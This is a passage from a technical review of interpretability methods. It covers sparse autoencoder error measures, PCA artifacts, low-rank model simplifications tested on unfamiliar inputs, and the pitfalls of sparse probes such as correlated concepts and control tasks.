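In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component holds 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for the content. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains 99.96% of the total variance, so its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.00037. Dividing 0.00037 by the content's share, 0.00112, gives 0.33, so the SAE misses a third of the content variance. The total FVU understates that error by a factor of about 890.

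| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAE's total FVU is 180 times lower than the Gemma SAE's, but its content FVU is higher. Content FVU only measures variance, and across these models it doesn't predict how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction is spliced into the model. The Pythia SAE misses less of the content than the Qwen SAE, yet its loss increase is twice as large. An increase of 0.115 means that the model gives the correct next token about 11% less probability on average. An SAE that misses a third of the content variance therefore doesn't necessarily lose a third of the model's knowledge.

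Not every SAE has this problem. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was only 2–5% higher than total FVU in the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 SAEs. It was typically about 99 times higher in Qwen Scope, but Qwen Scope was trained without extremely large activations. When Delisle and Tan left out the largest 0.8% of activations, the two scores were nearly equal. To interpret an FVU, readers therefore need to know which tokens it covers and how the researchers scaled them.

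### Latents that do not recur

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of latents matched between runs on Llama-3-8B, according to Delisle and Tan. The share varies a lot with the SAE. Delisle and Tan measured 47–66% in their own experiments, counting a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other run. Shi and colleagues cite a pair of small GPT-2 SAEs in which 94% of latents met the same threshold.

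In GPT-2, the most important latents were less likely to recur in another run than latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan measured each latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much worse the model predicted text. An average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The cause is again PC1. Suppose the SAE has to rebuild a signal of size a along PC1, whose direction is v. One latent with direction v and strength a is enough. But so are two latents that lean away from v in opposite directions:

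d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction at right angles to v. If both latents are active at strength a/(2 cos θ), their u parts cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. This works for any u and any angle θ below 90°, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. The experiment used TopK SAEs, which limit how many latents are active but not how strongly, so nothing in their training favors the single latent. Each run ends up with a different set of latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

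The same geometry explains why the tiles look so important. At an angle of 60°, both latents are active at strength a. Deleting one removes half of the PC1 signal and leaves 0.87a of u with nothing to cancel it. The total squared error is a², the same as if both latents were deleted. At steeper angles, deleting one causes more error than deleting both. The ablation therefore mostly measures the loss of a cancellation inside the SAE. Delisle and Tan confirmed this by removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1, which left the rebuilt PC1 intact. In GPT-2, this removal caused 97% of the original damage.

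Other tests support this. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the strength of the latents, which affects leaning latents more than aligned ones. The share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is weakest, 87% and 92% recurred without any correction. The simple geometry doesn't fully explain the penalty's effect, because most of the top 50 still leaned partly toward PC1, although they now leaned the same way in every run.

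The figure of 47 in 50 also depends on how researchers measure importance. Setting a latent to zero is a drastic change. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's active values with others typical of it, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2, but only 28% did in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking also raised GPT-2's recurrence rate, to 70%. Still, researchers commonly choose which latents to study by setting them to zero, and one who did this with this GPT-2 SAE and labeled the top 50 would mostly be describing latents specific to one training run.

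### What removing PC1 repairs

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call bypass. They subtract the PC1 part from every activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the PC1 part back before the activation returns to the model. In the models where important latents had recurred less often than average, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% with bypass.

Reconstruction also improved, much more in Qwen than in the other models. Qwen's content FVU fell from 0.330 to 0.218 and its splice cost from 0.115 to 0.065, while content FVU in the other models fell by only 1–5%. On tokens with massive activations, Qwen's original SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions that leaned toward PC1, which left about one for anything else.

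The most important latents also became more useful for changing behavior. In one test, Delisle and Tan tried to switch models between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. The success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen.

After bypass, the SAEs still miss 11–28% of the content variance. Across the whole dictionary, latents recur about as often as before in most models (in GPT-2, 44% compared with 47%), because the tiles were only about 1% of the latents. The accuracy of sparse probes hardly changes. Researchers who only want a more reproducible ranking don't need to retrain, since excluding latents that align with PC1 from an existing ranking worked about as well as retraining.

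The remaining disagreement between runs may be less serious than it looks. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little individually and tend to lie in subspaces that recur across runs. Two runs can thus learn different axes for the same few dimensions. A label for an unstable latent may then be accurate for one SAE but match no latent in the next.

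### The predictable part of the error

Removing PC1 corrects the measurement, but leaves open what the missing content is. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, made the first detailed study of this question. They asked how much of the residual a linear map B could predict from the original activation:

e = Bx + r

An SAE's residual, the activation x minus the SAE's reconstruction of it, can be split into Bx, the part a linear map B can predict from x, and r, the remainder, called nonlinear error. Suppose a feature lies along the third number of the activation and the SAE has no latent for it. The third number of the residual then equals the third number of the activation, so a linear map can copy it. A feature that the SAE never learned should therefore show up in Bx.

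For published SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained 15–72% of the variance in the residual, averaged over its coordinates. A similar map explained 70–95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are systematic rather than random.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, wider SAEs had a smaller predictable part of the error, but the rest, r, stayed about the same size as long as the number of active latents did. Engels and colleagues inferred that r contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn than the predictable part does. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on r left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents had label scores about 5 percentage points lower. These differences fit the inference but are too small to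 show that the two parts differ in kind. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

Later work has narrowed these conclusions. Shi and colleagues point out that an average over coordinates gives low-variance coordinates the same weight as high-variance ones, so the "about half of the error" that Engels and colleagues report need not be half of its variance. Shi and colleagues add that r is whatever a linear map failed to predict, which need not consist only of nonlinear features. Delisle and Tan's correction matters little here, because Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and ignored the first 200 tokens of each text.

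### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

Engels and colleagues measured what the residual contains. Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee had tested whether leaving it out affects the model more than its size would suggest. He replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more, and Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological. If he was right, SAEs tend to leave out information that the model needs for its predictions.

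In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the result but objected to the comparison. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random error falls largely in directions the model rarely uses. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two real activations from other texts as the direction of the error, and scaled it to the same size as the SAE error. They also tried the difference between two artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones. With either replacement, random errors did about as much damage as SAE errors. The damage was nearly equal at layer 6, but there were differences at other layers that Lee and Heimersheim could not explain.

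The reply removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a sum of features too. So if SAE errors contained features the model uses, we would expect them to do as much damage as such a difference does.

### Three explanations of the residual

Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom's 2024 post *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* listed several reasons why SAEs might perform imperfectly. Researchers may be training them badly, part of the signal may be dense or otherwise hard for an SAE to learn, or the basic assumptions may be wrong. The dictionary may also be too small. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

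If the residual consists of missing features, it should shrink as the dictionary grows or as the text becomes narrower. The predictable part does shrink in wider SAEs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers, using about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of comparable size, and a linear map could predict less of what they missed. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations, while latents from Gemma Scope responded to words such as "often" and "overall". An SAE trained on general text with a limited number of latents therefore seems to leave out rarer concepts, as Korznikov and colleagues also found with artificial data.

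O'Neill and colleagues cite two examples of what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. SAEs trained on the kind of text used to pretrain a chat model had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did. Training an SAE on one domain helps when researchers know which domain matters, but it helps less when they are looking for a behavior that nobody expects.

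If part of the activation is not a sparse sum of fixed directions, some error should remain however large the dictionary becomes. Shi and colleagues review the evidence for this. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls toward a constant above zero as the dictionary grows, and Engels and colleagues' r behaves similarly, but the constant is an extrapolation beyond the dictionary sizes that anyone has trained. Some concepts also lie on curves. GPT-2, for example, represents the days of the week in a circle. In Llama 3.1, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs cover such shapes with many latents that each respond to a small stretch, so a label for any one latent misses the shape. A curve doesn't have to leave a permanent error, though, because more latents can follow it more closely.

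If training is at fault, a better method should reduce the error without adding latents. Bypass did so in Qwen, removing a third of the content error, but it removed little in the other models. When Engels and colleagues used a better algorithm to choose the active latents, total FVU fell by only 3–5% and r barely changed. Longer training may matter more for the latents than for the error. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, while agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that reconstruction can look finished while latents from different runs are barely more alike than random directions. Some of the instability between runs may therefore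 come from stopping training too early.

Even a perfectly trained SAE might not find a model's features, because SAEs are trained to rebuild activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically that these two goals differ in general, but that the difference disappears when features are extremely sparse.

An experiment that varied one thing at a time could separate the explanations for the error. Researchers would remove PC1, fix the layer and the text, and train SAEs of several widths for much longer than usual. If longer training removes some of the error at a fixed width, that part came from poor training. Any further error that disappears as the width grows came from missing features. Researchers could then try to rebuild the remaining error with a method that allows dense or curved components. If that method needs fewer numbers than an SAE, that would be good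 evidence that the sparse, linear description is wrong for that part. Existing studies each vary only one or two of these things, and in different models, so nobody knows yet how much of the error each explanation accounts for.

### When the cause is in the residual

Whatever the residual contains, it can affect the model's output. Suppose the email classifier from the first section is a neural network, and its SAE has a latent for cue A, the suspicious link, but none for cue B, the forged sender address. On a message with only B, the classifier outputs yes even though no relevant latent is active. An analyst who explains decisions only in terms of named latents will either find no cause or wrongly attribute the decision to a latent that happened to be active.

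Attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its output on one prompt, can reveal this gap. Their nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the output, and their arrows show how strongly each node contributed to later ones. Some researchers add an error node for the residual at each layer and token, so that x = x̂ + e holds exactly. For the message with only B, the graph would then have a strong arrow from an error node to "yes". The arrow doesn't identify B, but it shows that the cause lies outside the named latents and indicates which layer and token to examine.

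Error nodes matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer, the model's performance collapsed. Ameisen and colleagues built graphs of an 18-layer model using cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. Even with 10 million latents, 39% of the influence from input to output passed through at least one error node, compared with 63% when they used separate transcoders for each layer. Part of the cross-layer transcoders' advantage may only reflect shorter paths, which have fewer chances to pass through an error node. When Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

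A graph with error nodes reproduces the model's output exactly only because the error nodes supply whatever the latents miss, so the exact match is not evidence that the latents explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so their graphs do not explain why the model attends to particular tokens.

An account can also miss a cause that the SAE has captured. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma-2-2B, found by Chanin and colleagues, that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to "short", also carries the information about its first letter. Removing that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing any other had little effect. Training encourages this arrangement because it penalizes two active latents more than one. In the simplest mathematical version,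 the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly, so the error node would be empty. An analyst who trusted the label "begins with S" would then have no warning that it fails on "short".

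## Summaries that keep only a few dimensions

An older way to summarize activations than a sparse autoencoder is to plot them on their first two or three principal components and describe the pattern. This method uses the same few directions for every activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses different latents for different activations. The description is faithful only if the discarded directions have little effect on the model.

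### How the method chooses dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by subtracting the average activation. For a direction v of length 1, the variance of the centered activations x along v is

variance along v = E[(v · x)²]

PC1 is the direction that makes this as large as possible. It is also the single direction that rebuilds the activations with the least error. By Pythagoras' theorem,

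‖x‖² = (v · x)² + ‖x − (v · x)v‖²

The left side doesn't depend on v, so a larger first term on the right means a smaller second term, which is the squared error. Course notes from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, derive PCA both ways. To compute the components, researchers usually use singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a table X with one activation per row:

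X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the directions, ordered from most to least variance, and the squared entries of Σ are proportional to those variances. A rank-k summary keeps the first k columns.

Like the FVU, these formulas depend only on the activations, not on what the network does with them. Suppose the email classifier from the first section stores two numbers for each message. The first is 10 if the message contains cue A and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it contains cue B and 0 otherwise. The next layer multiplies the second number by 10, adds the two, and outputs yes if the total exceeds 7.5, so either cue is enough. If each cue appears independently in half of the messages, the variances are 25 and 0.25, so the second number contributes about 1% of the total variance. A rank-one summary that keeps the first number and replaces the second with its average explains about 99% of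 the variance, but it gives the wrong answer on the quarter of messages that contain only B.

The percentages also depend on the sample. If only one message in 1,000 contained A, the variance of the first number would drop to about 0.1. The second number would then account for 71% of the variance and become PC1, even though the network had not changed. "Most of the variance" therefore describes the sampled activations, not what the model uses.

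### Features with little variance

Trained networks can show the same mismatch. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network with 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

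*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that computed two features, one easy and one hard. In the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with almost no sign of the hard one, which was represented in later components. Anyone who described the network from this plot would have missed the hard feature, which was half of what the network computed.

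Part of the difference comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. There are also several ways to compute a hard feature, and a network that mixes them spreads the variance over more directions. Neither reason is related to how much the outputs depend on the feature. Researchers can't apply one standard correction because the bias varies with the architecture, training method and task, and sometimes reverses.

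### Patterns that the method creates

PCA can also suggest structure where there is none. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

The steps ξ_t are independent and average zero, so the walk isn't heading anywhere. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. In the limit of a long walk, component k explains this share of the variance:

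ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore takes 61% and the second 15%. (The paper's text puts the first two together at about 80%, but its formula gives 76%.) The position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to

cos(πkt/n) / k

Along the first principal component, the walk appears to move steadily from one end to the other, while along the second it goes one way and then comes back. Plotting the two components against each other gives a parabola, and plotting other pairs gives looping figures called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions.

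The curves are smooth because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between two positions is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. This holds for every such walk, so they all have nearly the same shape, up to a rotation, and PCA finds that shape.

Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot how a network's weights change during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and got curves that closely resembled those of a random walk. A smooth arc in such a plot is therefore poor evidence that training went through an orderly series of stages. But the first principal component held more of the variance than it would in a random walk, particularly at the end of training. This difference suggests that the weights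 moved in a consistent direction for long periods, because a steady drift shows up in that component.

The same mistake is easy to make with activations. In many networks, each layer adds an update to the activation it receives, so the activations at successive layers form a path. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes plots of such paths that people had interpreted as showing two behaviors, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers. A random walk produces the same pattern. The post's author had also seen similar curves from a program that sampled network weights, and had mistakenly concluded that the sampler was drifting in some hidden direction.

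Such a curve can still be meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots how the outputs of several networks change over training, and warns that turning points in such plots can be artifacts. It treats a trend in its own plots as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs, measured separately, show the same trend.

Random walks are one case of a wider problem. If the similarity between two moments depends only on the time between them, the principal components are approximately waves, whatever produced the data. Shinn called the result "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper on neuroscience data. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Every neuron i carries the same bell-shaped signal z(t), with its own strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i:

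y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

There is only one signal, but the second term has the shape of the signal's slope, z′(t), which rises and then falls below zero. PCA returns this slope as a separate, wave-like component. Such shifts are hard to avoid when researchers pool neurons from different recording sessions, because the timing of an animal's responses varies.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, shows three sets of points with identical principal components. One is an oval cloud, one is several overlapping clouds, and one is a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA can't distinguish them because it uses only the variances and covariances. Dyer and Kording favor more flexible methods when the data require them, but warn that these can also mislead. One such method, designed to find rotations in neural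 activity, finds them even when they do not exist.

The most influential example may be from genetics. Starting in 1978, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and interpreted the gradients and waves they saw as traces of particular migrations. But PCA tends to produce such waves whenever nearby places are genetically similar, whatever the cause. The migrations may have happened, but the wave patterns alone are weak evidence for them.

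### Running the simplified model

A plot of a few components can't show whether the discarded ones matter. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this by discarding such components inside a working model and comparing the reduced version's predictions with the original's.

Friedman and colleagues' main task for the model was to complete strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and the 200,000 training strings went no deeper than 10. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They scored the model only on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their matching opening brackets.

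The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with two layers and activations of 32 numbers. In each layer, a component called an attention head produces a query for the current token and a key for each token so far, and draws most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The first layer appeared to work out the depth, and the second used it to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues made three kinds of stand-in by simplifying the second layer:

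- With SVD, they kept only the first few dimensions of the keys and queries.
- With clustering, they replaced each key or query with the center of the nearest of a small number of groups.
- With one-hot attention, they made the head attend only to the best-matching token.

They fitted the dimensions and the clusters to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, a stand-in with only four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On patterns that had not appeared in training, the original remained almost perfect, but the stand-in often disagreed with it. The two differed both on strings of up to 32 brackets and on longer ones, so length alone can't explain the gap. Someone who ran only the first test could wrongly conclude that the other 28 dimensions hardly matter.

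The original model also made errors on strings nested more deeply than any in training, getting about 75% right. A stand-in with eight dimensions made similar errors at shallower depths but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The leading dimensions appear to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but not finer distinctions between depths. The deeper brackets may also rely on directions that hardly varied in the 1,000 training strings.

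One-hot attention failed in the opposite way. It was faithful on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. On these strings, the original often gave the most attention to the correct bracket but also attended to others, which led to mistakes. "The head attends to the most recent open bracket" is therefore a good description of how to solve the task, but it predicts success in cases where this model fails.

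Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among characters the original model had predicted correctly. The prediction stayed the same less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions they tried.

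The largest gap came from a head that helped the model repeat words from earlier in the function. When the summary kept only 16 of the head's 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Unlike in the bracket experiment, the problem was already visible on familiar inputs. Gaps were smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from the nearby text.

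Some shifts caused no visible gap. The stand-ins did as well on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. In a third task, models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. There was a small but consistent gap on longer sequences, but none on new combinations with the verb "jump", which the models had seen only on its own. Earlier work had found that models that handle these combinations correctly represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so dimensions fitted to the familiar verbs would suit it too.

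These results do not show how often low-rank accounts fail in general, because the models were small and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They also suggest that fitting the dimensions to a wider range of inputs might shrink some gaps. That would not help with features that have little variance even in the wider sample, like the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

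### Later work on unfamiliar inputs

Observations on familiar inputs can sometimes predict what a model will do on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers elsewhere. The models' attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each would follow on unfamiliar ones. But when the researchers ablated the patterns, some turned out to suppress the rule they predicted. Someone who took such a pattern to be the mechanism behind the rule would have predicted the model's behavior correctly but been wrong about its cause.

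The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a simplified stand-in works in the same way as the original model. It raises the question of whether researchers who find no circuit for deception in a stand-in could conclude that the original is safe. The bracket experiment suggests that they could not, at least if they had checked the stand-in only on familiar inputs. A mechanism that matters only in unfamiliar situations could depend on the directions they discarded to make the stand-in. More generally, *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends using unfamiliar inputs to stress-test explanations of models.

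### When the structure is real

Some simple shapes in activations are real. Language models represent the months of the year in a circle, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the components of such a table are waves. The slowest pair of waves gives month m the position

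(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

which is a point on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove this for simple word-embedding models, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and find that large language models match the prediction. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many of the statistics at once. The season would be a natural candidate, since words like "snow" and "beach" also indicate the time of year.

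*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other symmetries, including that of a sphere on which language models place stars and other objects in the sky.

This is nearly the same mathematics that produces phantom oscillations. In both cases the components correctly describe how the points are arranged, but people may draw wrong conclusions from the arrangement. The circle is good evidence that a model places December next to January. It does not show that the model moves around the circle to calculate which month comes four months after November, because the circle follows from the statistics of the text. To show that, researchers would have to change the activation's position on the circle and see whether the answer changes as expected.

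Low-rank accounts also have an advantage over many other summaries because researchers can run them. The stand-in for the bracket model used four dimensions instead of 32 and was adequate on familiar patterns. Friedman and colleagues could find where it failed because it made a definite prediction for every string.

### Checks for low-rank accounts

If the evidence is a curve or a large share of variance, researchers should compare it with a random process that shares the ordinary properties of the data. Shuffling the points of a path through training or through the layers destroys its smoothness, so even a pure random walk would look highly structured next to its shuffled copies. Parallel analysis, a common method for choosing the number of components, has the same weakness if its random comparison data are not smooth. A better test keeps the individual steps, reverses a random subset of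 them, and adds them up again. If PC1 explains a larger share of the variance in the real path than in nearly all of these copies, the path probably has a consistent direction.

Researchers should also vary the rank and measure how often the reduced model agrees with the original. In the email example, adding a second dimension raises the explained variance only from 99% to 100% but raises agreement from 75% to 100%. A jump in agreement after nearly all the variance is explained reveals a direction that affects the model's output despite its small variance. Standard ways of choosing the rank, such as testing how well the components reconstruct held-out data, can't reveal such a direction because they don't use the model's output.

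The third check is to run the stand-in on inputs that differ from the sample in a known way, such as deeper nesting or another programming language. The directions should stay fixed, because refitting them to the new inputs would show whether some low-rank account works there, but not whether the original one does. The stand-in's predictions should be compared with the model's own, including its mistakes, because a stand-in that is right more often than the model is also unfaithful. Friedman and colleagues found that, even in Java, the stand-ins agreed with the original code models less often on characters the models had predicted wrongly than on those they had predicted correctly.

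## Sparse probes: what can be read from a model and what the model uses

A sparse probe, like a low-rank summary, keeps only a small part of an activation. It reads one chosen concept from a few latents or neurons, which gives a very short description of the model, such as "this latent detects French".

### How researchers build a sparse probe

Let z_i be the activity of latent i on a text, and let S be a set of k latents. The probe estimates the probability that the text has the concept as

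p = σ(b + Σ_{i∈S} w_i z_i)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the probe sets the weights w_i and the constant b. With k = 1, the probe amounts to a threshold on a single latent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for neurons, and others later applied it to SAEs.

The hard part is choosing S. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with k. Researchers therefore usually score latents one at a time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the difference between two averages:

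score_i = |average z_i on texts with the concept − average z_i on texts without it|

They kept the k latents with the highest scores and fitted the probe to those. Delisle and Tan instead ranked latents by mutual information, which measures how much you learn about the label from knowing whether a latent fires. Both rules are fast, but they can miss a latent that helps only in combination with another.

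### Three claims behind one accuracy figure

Suppose a one-latent probe for French is right on 98% of new texts. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a latent for French and uses it when it writes French. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **The activations carry the information.** Accuracy on new texts supports this only if the probe didn't learn the task by itself and isn't reading some other property that goes along with French.
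- **Those few latents store it.** The latents should be active on nearly all French text and little else, across varied inputs, and a probe on the full activation should do hardly any better.
- **The model acts on it.** Removing or changing the latents should change the output as the claim predicts, and changing others by the same amount should not.

Precision and recall help test claims about what a latent stores. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a latent with high precision and low recall may represent something narrower than its label, such as French nouns when the label is "French text". Low precision with high recall suggests that the latent represents a broader concept or responds to several unrelated things.

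### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) is an early and influential paper that described the problem. It studied probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A flexible probe can do this by recognizing words and memorizing their usual labels, even if the activations contain no grammatical information.

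To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, and its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

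*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using baselines for probes but argues against the control task because it rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that directly accounts for the probe's complexity.

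Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

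Control tasks detect memorization, but a one-latent probe has only two adjustable numbers, so it can memorize very little. It can still track the wrong concept, even when it is highly selective.

### When two concepts occur together

Suppose the email classifier's SAE has a latent F for cue B, the forged sender address, and a latent U for urgent wording. An analyst wants a one-latent probe for forged addresses and collects 500 messages with forged addresses and 500 with genuine ones. Urgent wording appears in 490 of the messages with forged addresses and 10 of those with genuine ones.

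Latent U is active at strength 1 on every urgent message and no others. Latent F is active at strength 1 on 475 of the forged messages and on no genuine ones. The score from the formula above is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 for U and 0.95 for F, so the analyst picks U. The analyst would also pick U by accuracy, because U makes 20 errors and F makes 25. Testing on new messages from the same source would not reveal the mistake either.

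The analyst then collects 1,000 messages in which half of the forged ones and half of the genuine ones are urgent:

| Latent | Accuracy when the concepts co-occur | Accuracy when they are separated |
|---|---|---|
| U (urgent wording) | 98% | 50% |
| F (forged address) | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The separated sample shows that F is the better detector of forged addresses. To show that the classifier uses F, the analyst has to take a forged message without a suspicious link and set F and U to zero, one at a time. If the output changes from yes to no when F is zeroed but stays the same when U is zeroed, the classifier relies on F.

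The same thing happens with real data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The latent fired mainly on periods and other punctuation, and in that dataset the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a period. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies that all came from one role-play template and honest answers that all came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

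The choice of negative examples determines which concepts a probe can separate. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians may detect people in general if the negatives are random words, or anything political if the negatives are the names of other people. A researcher has to think of the likely confusions in advance and include examples of each.

### Feature absorption

A probe can also find the right latent and still be wrong about where the model stores the concept. The earlier example of a latent for words beginning with S that does not activate on "short" comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*. They call this failure feature absorption, and simple arithmetic shows why the sparsity penalty encourages it.

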